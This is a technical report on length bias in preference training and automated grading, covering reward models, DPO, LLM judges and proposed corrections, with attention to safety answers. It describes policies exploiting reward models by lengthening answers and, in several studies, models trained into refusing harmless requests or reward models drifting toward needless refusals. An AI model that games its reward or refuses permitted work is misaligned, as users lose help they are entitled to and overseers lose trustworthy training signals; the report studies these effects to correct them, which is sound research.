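# Length bias in preference training and in automated grading of safety-relevant answers

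## Preference pairs, graders and what counts as length bias

Length bias, in the training and testing of language models, is a change in the verdict on an answer caused by its length alone, when content and quality stay the same. It can favour long answers or short ones. Developers shape and compare chatbots largely through verdicts on which of two answers is better, so length bias in those verdicts can end up in the chatbots. Most of the research concerns general helpfulness, where a longer answer often does contain more. The problem is harder in safety, where the right reply to a dangerous request may be a single sentence and the wrong one may run to several pages.

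### Preference pairs and their uses

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model produces two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. A second language model now often does the picking instead. The pair doesn't record why an answer was chosen, so a choice made for accuracy looks the same as one made for length.

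One use of these pairs is to train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a numerical score, r. The usual bridge between scores and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A about a 73% chance of winning. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the recorded verdicts by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Reinforcement learning then trains a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy.

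Length can affect the predicted preference through r. Suppose someone rewrites answer B at twice the length without adding any content, and the reward model now scores it 2.5 instead of 1. A's predicted chance of winning drops from 73% to 38%, so B becomes the favourite even though it is no better than before.

The second use is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same Bradley–Terry formula, so a preference for length in the records can also enter the policy this way.

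The third use is ranking models. Two finished models answer the same prompts, and a grader picks a winner each time. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Some leaderboards publish a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. When there are many models, the Bradley–Terry formula can be used to give each one a single score and rank them.

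### Graders of two answers and graders of one

The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that compares, scores or classifies answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) sorts LLM judging into pointwise (one answer at a time), pairwise (two side by side) and listwise (several put in order). Pointwise and pairwise judging matter most in this report.

Safety tests often grade one answer at a time. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) tested a new safety-training method at OpenAI. A reasoning model labelled each answer safe or unsafe, with no category for borderline answers. Helpfulness was scored separately from 1 to 4, and only safe answers counted towards it. Because answers were not compared with each other, none could win by being longer than a rival. Length could still affect the safety label, since a long answer has more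 room both for an unsafe sentence and for reassuring disclaimers.

Side-by-side comparison seems to be more fragile than scoring each answer alone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers to open-ended questions, rewrote the losing answer to make it wordier, and had four LLM judges evaluate the pair again. The rewrite reversed the result about 35% of the time in side-by-side comparison, and about 9% of the time when the same judges scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. Not all of these reversals count as length bias, because the wordier versions also had more elaborate vocabulary, and with open-ended questions there is no independent way to check that the rewriting left quality unchanged.

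A second test by Tripathi and colleagues had such a check, because its prompts included formatting rules that a program could verify. Both answers in each pair obeyed all the rules. Judges that scored each answer separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. Judges that compared the answers directly declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the instructions allowed ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result for two small OpenAI models. Their scores for the paired answers differed on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, yet they still picked winners in direct comparison, and on many questions the winner changed from one run to the next. When two answers are about equally good, a judge forced to choose between them has to use something other than quality, and it can always use length.

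The two methods can also disagree because they measure different things. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had more than 700 clinicians make 26,804 comparisons between answers to medical questions and also rate answers for harmlessness and accuracy on a scale from −2 to +2. The model that ranked first by preference failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the model that ranked second. The models did not all face the same cases, so this gap is only approximate.

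In 46% of about 5,200 comparisons with full ratings, clinicians rated the answer they chose no more harmless than the one they rejected. They rated it less harmless in only 4% of comparisons. In most of the 46%, then, the two answers got the same harmlessness rating and something else decided the vote.

### Length bias and mere correlation

Length may have influenced the clinicians' choices, since the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones. Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness together accounted for slightly more of the votes than accuracy and harmlessness did. But clarity and completeness are merits, and complete answers tend to be long. The finding is equally consistent with clinicians favoring length itself and with their favoring complete answers.

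Much of the evidence on reward models has the same gap. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots reward against length for 4,000 answers, scored by a reward model trained on a well-known dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Longer answers scored higher, and the paper treats this as a departure from what people want. That may be right, but the plot would look similar if the longer answers were simply better. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as high scores for long responses "regardless of the actual helpfulness", but a correlation between length and reward cannot establish that the scores are unrelated to helpfulness.

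A comparison of two answers that differ only in length would establish length bias. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of any attribute on a reward model in this way, as the average change in reward when the attribute changes and the rest of the answer stays the same. In practice, no rewriter changes only the intended attribute. A language model told to shorten a text and change nothing else will also fix the typos, and the reward model may respond to those corrections.

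Reber and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite each answer twice. The rewriter shortens a long answer, then lengthens the short version again. The researchers compare the scores of these two rewrites and leave out the original. Both rewrites have had their typos fixed, so the effect of fixing them cancels out. On several leading reward models of the time, this method gave a much smaller effect of length than the plain correlation did, and the researchers suggest that "length bias" in rewards may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement.

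That conclusion depends on the side effects of rewriting being the same in both directions, so that they cancel. This is more plausible for typos than for length. Lengthening tends to add material and shortening tends to remove it, so the estimate probably still includes some effect of changed content, which could push it up or down. Still, the result is good reason to distrust any claim of length bias based on a scatter plot.

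Mathematics problems offer a cleaner test, because a correct solution remains correct at any length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose, but none of the five did so. An older model favoured the verbose correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a concise incorrect answer above a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues explicitly require indifference to length only when correctness is fixed, not in general.

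Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that even a very large set of preference pairs could not settle the matter without such experiments. They call a feature spurious if it carries no further information about an answer's true quality once the prompt and the answer's other features are known. Many different reward functions fit the same verdicts equally well. Length is spurious under some of these functions but not others, and preference data alone cannot fully separate the two cases. Separating them requires an outside check on quality, such as the answer key to a mathematics problem.

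### The same answer, but longer

Answers to safety questions are hard to grade because there is rarely an answer key and because the kind of answer largely determines its length. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of reply to a doubtful request: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offers something else, a vague or general reply (called partial compliance), and full compliance. For most purposes, three broader terms are enough. A refusal declines the request, a partial answer gives only the safe part of what was asked, and compliance does everything the user asked.

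One request in that study is only slightly doubtful. A user asks for some classic jokes that have stood the test of time. The user may be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or may want material to use against some group of people. A refusal could be "I can't help with that." A partial answer might explain that lasting jokes tend to be short and rely on a pun or a misunderstanding, without telling any. A compliant answer would list ten jokes.

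Now make each reply three times as long and keep it the same reply.

For the refusal, the only faithful way is padding: a second apology, the same sentence in other words. Anything more useful alters it. Add a reason or a suggestion and it becomes a different kind of refusal in the classification above. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show that the difference has consequences. They trained language models to imitate refusals of harmful requests, in versions with and without the stock sentence of refusal and with and without the reasons. They then asked the models harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program). The figures for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, were these:

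| Refusals in the training data | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|
| Stock sentence only | 46% |
| Stock sentence and reasons | 40% |
| Reasons only | 65% |
| First sentence of the reasons only | 69% |

The last row is a control for length. The first sentence of the reasons is about as long as the stock sentence, yet the two taught the model quite different habits. The full reasons are much longer but had nearly the same effect as their first sentence. Three other models showed the same pattern, and Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% or below throughout. These results show that a comparison of short and long refusals may actually compare refusals with different content. They do not measure length bias, because the models were trained by imitation, without preference pairs.

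The partial answer is a harder case, because lengthening it can turn it into compliance. More general remarks about humour would only make it duller, but enough added detail would eventually include an actual joke. Where that line falls matters little for jokes. Yuan and colleagues point out that a request about biology or computer security can be safe to answer in outline and dangerous to answer in full, so the added detail may be the harm. People also have trouble seeing the line. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that annotators who sorted replies into refusals, partial refusals and compliance agreed on the partial refusals only 49% of the time.

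When the request is for jokes, compliance is the only kind of reply that is easy to lengthen. It can be padded with chat between the jokes, but the natural way to lengthen it is to add more jokes, which is more compliance. If the request is harmful, the longer answer then does more harm, so a grader that penalizes length and a grader that penalizes content will both mark it down.

Length and refusal are also confounded in the test sets. *RewardBench* (2024), a standard test of reward models, contains safety pairs in which the right choice is to refuse, and others in which the request only sounds dangerous and the right choice is to comply. A reward model that only favoured short text would do well on the first kind and badly on the second, and one that only favoured long text would do the reverse. A good score on just one kind therefore does not show whether the model judges refusals well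 or merely prefers one length.

The report next covers four views of the cause of length bias and its remedy: that the recorded preferences already contain the bias, that the training loss creates it, that length carries information and corrections overshoot, and that removing length bias strengthens other biases. It then tests these views on safety with three questions: what training does with pairs whose safe answer is the shorter one, how much length influences safety graders, and whether length-controlled grading corrects their verdicts.

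## The view that length bias comes from the recorded preferences

On this view, length bias starts with the people and LLM judges who compare answers. They tend to prefer the longer of two answers, a reward model or policy learns this preference from their choices, and training amplifies it. If this is right, developers should correct the recorded preferences, or the reward that a model learns from them, and can leave the training loss roughly as it is.

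### Evidence that reward models learn length

Preference training has been associated with longer outputs from early on. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using people's choices between summaries, and its outputs grew longer. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the summaries people preferred were slightly longer, averaging 37.9 tokens (words or parts of words) against 35.2 for the rejected ones. Other groups saw similar growth in outputs over the next three years but mostly dismissed it as an artefact of the reinforcement learning algorithm, according to *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023).

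Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models by reinforcement learning on three sets of preferences about helpfulness. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, judged by people. Stack has answers to technical questions, with upvotes deciding which is preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers after being told to make one of them unhelpful. The researchers sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin. Length is nearly constant within a bin, so any gain there had to come from something else.

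| Dataset | Mean length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Correlation of reward with length | Same correlation, length-balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few bins contained both. With a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%. On Stack, the starting model already wrote close to the length limit, so it could gain little by writing more.

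The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, which was highest at a fixed target length. Simulated annotators (language models standing in for people) preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the full reward models had given 58%, 58% and 63%.

Even if the reward models learned only length, the simulated annotators were probably not just rewarding padding. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, the win rate was only 48%, although these answers averaged 141 tokens and those from the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118. Training for length had therefore improved something besides length, and some of the gain attributed to length probably came from content. The researchers suspect that the penalty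 for diverging from the reference model discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length by describing more.

The last column of the table is the best evidence for the view. Singhal and colleagues first tried to stop answers from growing longer during reinforcement learning, by penalising length, dropping long outputs or increasing the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Some of these runs failed to train, and in the rest answers still ended up longer than the starting model's. They then balanced the preference pairs so that the chosen answer was shorter than the rejected one as often, and by as much, as it was longer. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward model's correlation with length disappeared, though the model also lost some accuracy, which a later section discusses. On RLCD the correlation barely changed, so an imbalance in length cannot be the only source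 of the bias.

The evidence on AI labellers is less direct. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. But an answer that uses a wider range of words may also contain more information.

### The size of the bias in the data

In open preference datasets, the longer answer is chosen 56% to 63% of the time, according to a count by Singhal and colleagues cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, one of the most widely used, contains about 169,000 pairs of conversations between a person and an assistant. It is relevant here because it includes requests that an assistant should refuse.

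In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report that chosen responses in this dataset average about 956 characters and rejected ones about 940. The chosen responses are therefore longer by about 16 characters on average, which is just under three words and less than 2%.

The percentage is probably misleading, because the count seems to include more than the responses. Oprea and Bâra do not state what text they measured, but their printed sample from the dataset shows the whole conversation in both columns, identical up to the assistant's last reply. Park and colleagues give 79.6 tokens for the chosen replies and 75.7 for the rejected ones. Eighty tokens of English are about 320 characters, a third of 956. The rest is most likely dialogue that both columns share.

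Text shared by the chosen and rejected replies cancels out when their lengths are subtracted, and the two counts agree on the difference. It is 16 characters, or about four tokens, in one count and 3.9 tokens in Park and colleagues' count. When only the replies are counted, the chosen ones are about 5% longer. This difference is still small compared with the standard deviation of reply length, which is about 74 tokens. None of these counts holds quality fixed, so none measures length bias directly.

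### How a small bias could double the length of answers

Park and colleagues used DPO to train one 2.8-billion-parameter model on the helpful-and-harmless pairs and another on the Reddit summaries. The models' answers were, on average, about twice as long as those in the data. On the helpful-and-harmless pairs, most of the increase in length happened within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

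Their explanation turns on what DPO does with answers unlike those it was trained on. The trained policy π and the reference model π_ref together define an implicit reward for any answer y to a prompt x:

implicit reward = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between this reward and length on the training pairs. But length accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained policy wrote, many of which were much longer than the training answers. They conclude that the policy exploits the reward outside the range of the data, where no verdicts constrain it. Reward models in ordinary reinforcement learning fail in a similar way when the policy produces text unlike what the annotators saw.

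Some of the correlation between length and implicit reward would appear whatever the annotators preferred. The implicit reward is a sum with one term per token. On text that the policy itself produces, those terms average above zero because the policy gives its own text more probability than the reference model does, so longer answers get more implicit reward. This is a reason to suspect that the loss contributes to length bias as well as the data.

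An obvious objection to the whole view is that a four-token difference cannot double the length of an answer. It can, at least on paper. For a given reward r, the policy that best balances reward against distance from the reference model has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose annotators' preference for length adds 0.001 to the reward for each token. An answer 100 tokens longer than an equally good one then gets 0.1 more reward, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 52.5% chance of being preferred, an edge that hardly anyone would notice in a dataset. But with β at 0.1, the odds that the policy produces the longer answer instead of the shorter one rise by a factor of exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. For an answer 300 tokens longer, the factor is about 20. With β at 0.5, the factor for 100 extra tokens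 is only 1.2. In the experiments, answers were also longer at lower values of β.

The calculation assumes that each extra token adds the same reward, even at lengths the annotators rarely saw. If that assumption holds, a small bias is enough to cause a large change in behaviour, but the data are not enough to establish that it does.

The average difference in length is also an incomplete measure of what a dataset teaches. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO for a simplified policy whose preferences are a weighted sum of features. Some features carry an answer's real quality and others, such as length, are spurious. They show that training generally gives a spurious feature some weight if chosen and rejected answers differ in it on average, or if it is correlated with quality across the pairs. With a single quality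 feature, and length as the only spurious one, their result reduces to this:

weight on length ∝ Q · m_L − C · m_Q

The term m_L is the average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers, and m_Q is the average difference in quality. Q is the average squared difference in quality. C is the average product of the length and quality differences, which is positive when the longer answer in a pair tends to be better. The constant of proportionality is positive and grows as length and quality become harder to tell apart.

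A dataset can therefore cause length bias even when its average length difference is zero. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method for cancelling average differences in style, but acknowledges that this leaves the effect of correlation in place. More data of the same kind doesn't help either, because every term is an average that doesn't change as the dataset grows.

But the second term has a minus sign, so if lengths balance on average and longer answers are generally better, the weight on length comes out negative and the policy favours short answers. The slightly negative correlations that Singhal and colleagues got from balanced data fit this, though they are small enough to be noise, and the RLCD result doesn't fit. Correlation with quality can explain why balancing fails to remove length bias, but in this simple case it does not explain why answers get longer. The view still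 depends on a small average bias and a low β to explain that, and the loss may contribute too.

### A length term inside DPO

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the reward and work out what DPO then becomes. Write |y| for the number of tokens in an answer and α for the size of the penalty per token. The policy should now maximise the average of r(x,y) − α|y|, again with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model. The best policy has the same form as before, with the penalised reward in place of r:

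π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x,y) − α|y|) / β ) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + α|y| + β · log Z(x)

In this derivation r is still the reward behind the annotators' verdicts, including any liking they have for length. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of the chosen answer y_c and the rejected answer y_r. Both answer the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel and leave the margin:

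margin = β · log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β · log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) + α(|y_c| − |y_r|)

Training minimises the average of −log σ(margin), exactly as in ordinary DPO. The last term is the only change.

The term adds to the margin when the chosen answer is longer. This is the intended sign, because the policy learns less from a pair with a large margin. Training weights each pair by σ(−margin). At the start of training the two log-ratios are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, the value Park and colleagues used in one of their helpful-and-harmless comparisons, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1 and a weight of 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. In effect, the term attributes part of the preference to length, and the policy learns from the rest. The term doesn't take the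 kind of answer into account, so it also gives extra weight to a short refusal that was preferred to a long reply, which a later section discusses.

In the experiments, the term kept answers close to the starting model's length. When GPT-4 compared these answers with the dataset's preferred ones, the win rate rose slightly on the helpful-and-harmless data and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, a similar win rate with much shorter answers is a fairly good result.

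The larger gains that Park and colleagues report, close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, come from comparing models whose answers are equally long. The regularised models in that comparison also had a lower β and had moved further from the reference model, so the gain does not come from the penalty alone. The penalty is useful because developers can let a model move further from the reference model without making its answers longer. These results all come from one small model size and two datasets.

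### Reward models with the length taken out

If training uses a separate reward model, developers can correct it before training a policy on it. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token from its score. *ODIN* (2024), by Chen and colleagues, instead gives the reward model two outputs that share internal features. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to, while the two together have to predict the recorded verdicts. The length output is meant to absorb the bias, so the policy trains only on the other one.

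ODIN measures the link between length and reward with the ordinary correlation coefficient, which captures only straight-line relationships. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let the relationship bend. Their method has three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model on preference pairs and leave its length bias alone.
2. They train a small second network that sees only the length of an answer and tries to predict the reward model's score. It learns a curve of reward against length.
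3. They train the reward model further on two goals at once, predicting the verdicts and being uncorrelated with the curve. The two networks take turns, eight steps each, so that the curve keeps up with whatever bias remains.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones. The flattening is also evidence against the assumption, in the calculation above, that every extra token earns the same reward.

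Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on part of the helpful-and-harmless data, where the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of test pairs. For the last two columns of the table, each reward model relabelled 8,000 pairs and a policy trained on them by DPO. The win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4 as judge. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when the rejected answer is longer | Length-controlled win rate | Mean answer length (tokens) |
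|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Bias Fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

The uncorrected model is much better at recognising good answers when they are also the longer ones. Bias Fitting closes about two-thirds of that gap, and overall accuracy hardly changes, at 69.8% against 70.1%. ODIN and the length penalty close much less of the gap on this data. With a second model, Gemma2-9B, Bias Fitting again came first after DPO training, but its length-controlled win rate was only about two points higher than the uncorrected reward model's.

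Stage three removes everything in the reward that length can predict, including any real quality that correlates with length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that human preferences are entirely independent of length.

Their results also show growth in length that the reward model alone does not explain. When the uncorrected reward model picked the best of eight answers from the starting model, its picks averaged 148 tokens, while a policy trained by DPO on the same reward model's labels averaged 254. With the corrected reward model, the averages were 125 and 174. Some difference is expected because picking is limited to answers the starting model already writes, but DPO lengthened answers even when the labels came from a reward model with most of its length bias removed.

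### Training on ties and reweighting the pairs

The remaining remedies change the training pairs and leave the loss and the reward model's design as they are. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature. For length, a tie would pair an answer with an equally good but longer version. They pick one of the two at random to record as chosen, then run ordinary DPO training on the ties and the real pairs together.

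Labelling ties by coin flip gives the policy no information about which answer is better, but it raises the loss when the policy relies on length. If the policy's margin on a tie is m, its average loss over both outcomes of the coin is −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]. This is lowest, at 0.69, when m is zero, and rises to 1.13 if the policy favours the longer answer with a margin of 2. Training on ties therefore pushes the weight on length towards zero. It has no direct effect on the weight on quality, because the two answers do not differ in quality.

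For the simplified policy, Moya and colleagues also calculate that the weight drops to at most 37.5% of its former size if a quarter of the training pairs are ties and the squared differences in the spurious feature are, on average, five times as large in the ties as in the real pairs.

Their test on a language model involved preferences between made-up hotels, not length. Price, distance and rating determined a hotel's quality, while spurious features such as lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with it in the training data. Ordinary DPO picked the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data, but only 64% of the time when the researchers reversed that correlation. Training with ties raised the second figure to 87% and left the first at 92%. This required a lot of ties, about 70% of the training mixture. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues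 (2026), gets similar reductions in reliance on spurious features with fewer ties. It chooses ties on which the policy already has a strong preference, because a tie has no effect if the policy is indifferent between the two options.

Ties are hard to make for length because someone has to write a longer version of an answer that is exactly as good. Reber and colleagues faced the same rewriting problem when they tried to measure length bias. A trustworthy judge also has to call the two versions equal. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that developers can only tie answers that look equally good to a careful judge. The person who replied agreed that tie training cannot get past that judge's own errors. If careful judges also like length, the ties they choose will leave some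 of the bias in.

Wang and colleagues reweight the existing pairs instead of adding new ones. They started with a 9-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 75,000 pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose answers come in plain and elaborate versions. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one in Easy comparisons, and the reverse is true in Hard comparisons. The reward model scored 87.6% on Easy comparisons and 42.4%, which is below chance, on Hard ones.

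The researchers then estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's errors on each group of comparisons (the pair's "susceptibility"). They used these estimates to calculate weights that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained it from the start with those weights. About 5% of pairs got negative weights, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points to 56.6% on Hard, fell by 14.0 points on Easy, and stayed about the same overall. Because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, the gain is better evidence about length and formatting as RM-Bench varies them than about bias in general.

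The correction caused a large drop in accuracy on one kind of RM-Bench comparison, safety prompts that a model should answer, where the right choice is a full reply and the wrong one is a refusal. On the Easy comparisons of this kind, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a reply had beaten a refusal and was more than twice as long. The reweighting had cut these pairs to an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the dataset as a whole. It reduced their weight because they fit the pattern of a long answer winning, but they were also the pairs that taught the reward model not to prefer needless refusals.

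When the researchers set the weights of those pairs back to 1 and trained again, the loss on these prompts shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard remained. A more detailed target, with a separate correction for each of five categories of prompt, reduced the loss to 1.7 points without resetting any weights. It produced a smaller gain on Hard, 10.2 points, and lowered the score on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

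## The view that the training loss creates length bias

On this view, length bias can arise even when the recorded preferences contain none. The DPO loss scores an answer by adding up one number per token, so a long answer can get a score further from zero than a short one. Biased preferences may make the problem worse, but correcting them would not end it. The proposed remedy is to change the loss, usually by length normalisation, which replaces the sum with an average.

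One reason to take this view seriously is that responses still grew longer when Zhao and colleagues ran DPO with labels from their corrected reward model.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Without the length term that Park and colleagues added, the DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(m), where the margin m is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's:

m = β · log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β · log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) )

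A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) )

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. A token's log-ratio is positive if training made the token more likely and negative if training made it less likely. If every token's log-ratio is 0.01, a 50-token answer has an implicit reward of 0.5β and a 200-token answer has one of 2β.

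Each pair changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x) ]

∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and σ(−m) is the pair's weight, as before. A 200-token answer contributes 200 terms to the bracket, while a 50-token answer contributes only 50. Length also affects the weight, because the margin m is a difference between two sums.

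Neither effect means that DPO favours long answers once training has fully minimised the loss. With unlimited data, the best policy is the one given in the previous section, π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Two answers that annotators like equally have the same reward r, so they keep the relative odds that the reference model gave them, whatever their lengths. The longer answer has smaller log-ratios per token. Summing the log-probabilities of the tokens is the correct way to get the log-probability of an answer. Any length bias that the loss creates must therefore arise before the loss is fully minimised, since real training stops after a few passes through a limited dataset, or on answers that the data do not cover.

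### Two arguments against adding up tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that summing over tokens distorts the comparison between the chosen and rejected answers. A chosen answer much longer than the rejected one has more terms in its sum, so its reward is too high, while the reward for a much shorter one is too low. They conclude that DPO learns from long, plausible chosen answers and neglects short, sound ones.

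The direction of the distortion depends on the signs of the log-ratios. Each cell in the table below gives the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' summed log-ratios, before multiplication by β. In all nine pairs, the chosen answer's average log-ratio is 0.01 higher than the rejected answer's, so a comparison of averages would treat the pairs alike.

| Average log-ratio per token | Both 100 tokens | Chosen 200, rejected 50 | Chosen 50, rejected 200 |
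|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen +0.02, rejected +0.01 | 1.0 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Chosen +0.005, rejected −0.005 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Chosen −0.01, rejected −0.02 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 3.5 |

The top row matches the argument. In the middle row, it makes no difference which answer is longer. In the bottom row, training has made both answers less likely, which happens in DPO (a later section explains why), and the distortion is reversed.

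It is also doubtful that a high reward leads to more learning. A large margin lowers the pair's weight, so a pair with an inflated reward counts for less in later updates. The only part of the argument left is the unequal number of terms in the bracket, where 200 tokens push one way and 50 push the other.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and compare the sizes of the results:

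|∂loss/∂π(y_c|x)| / |∂loss/∂π(y_r|x)| = π(y_r|x) / π(y_c|x)

Long answers have tiny probabilities. If each token has a probability of one half, 50 extra tokens make an answer about 10^15 times less likely. When the chosen answer is longer, it is therefore far less likely than the rejected one, and Liu and colleagues infer that training concentrates on making it more likely. When the rejected answer is longer, they infer that training suppresses it and does little to make the short chosen answer more likely.

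The ratio overstates the effect of length. Training changes the model's parameters, and a change in parameters moves a tiny probability by a proportionally tiny amount, which cancels the enormous factor. The answers enter the gradient through their log-probabilities, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to these are −βσ(−m) and +βσ(−m), which are equal in size at any length. Length still affects the gradient, but only through the number of token terms and the weight.

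### SamPO and LD-DPO in experiments

Weak arguments can still lead to useful methods. Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, counts equally many tokens from both answers. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50, SamPO draws 50 tokens at random from the chosen answer and adds up log-ratios for those alone. Averaged over many draws, the margin is

m = β · min(|y_c|, |y_r|) · (average log-ratio of y_c − average log-ratio of y_r)

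SamPO therefore compares the two answers' per-token averages and scales the difference by the length of the shorter answer. It would give every pair in the table above a positive margin.

To test whether DPO depends on length, Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences about general helpfulness. The chosen answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, separately on each set and on the full dataset, and averaged its scores on five benchmarks, including mathematics and instruction-following. Before this training, the model averaged 49.7.

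| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

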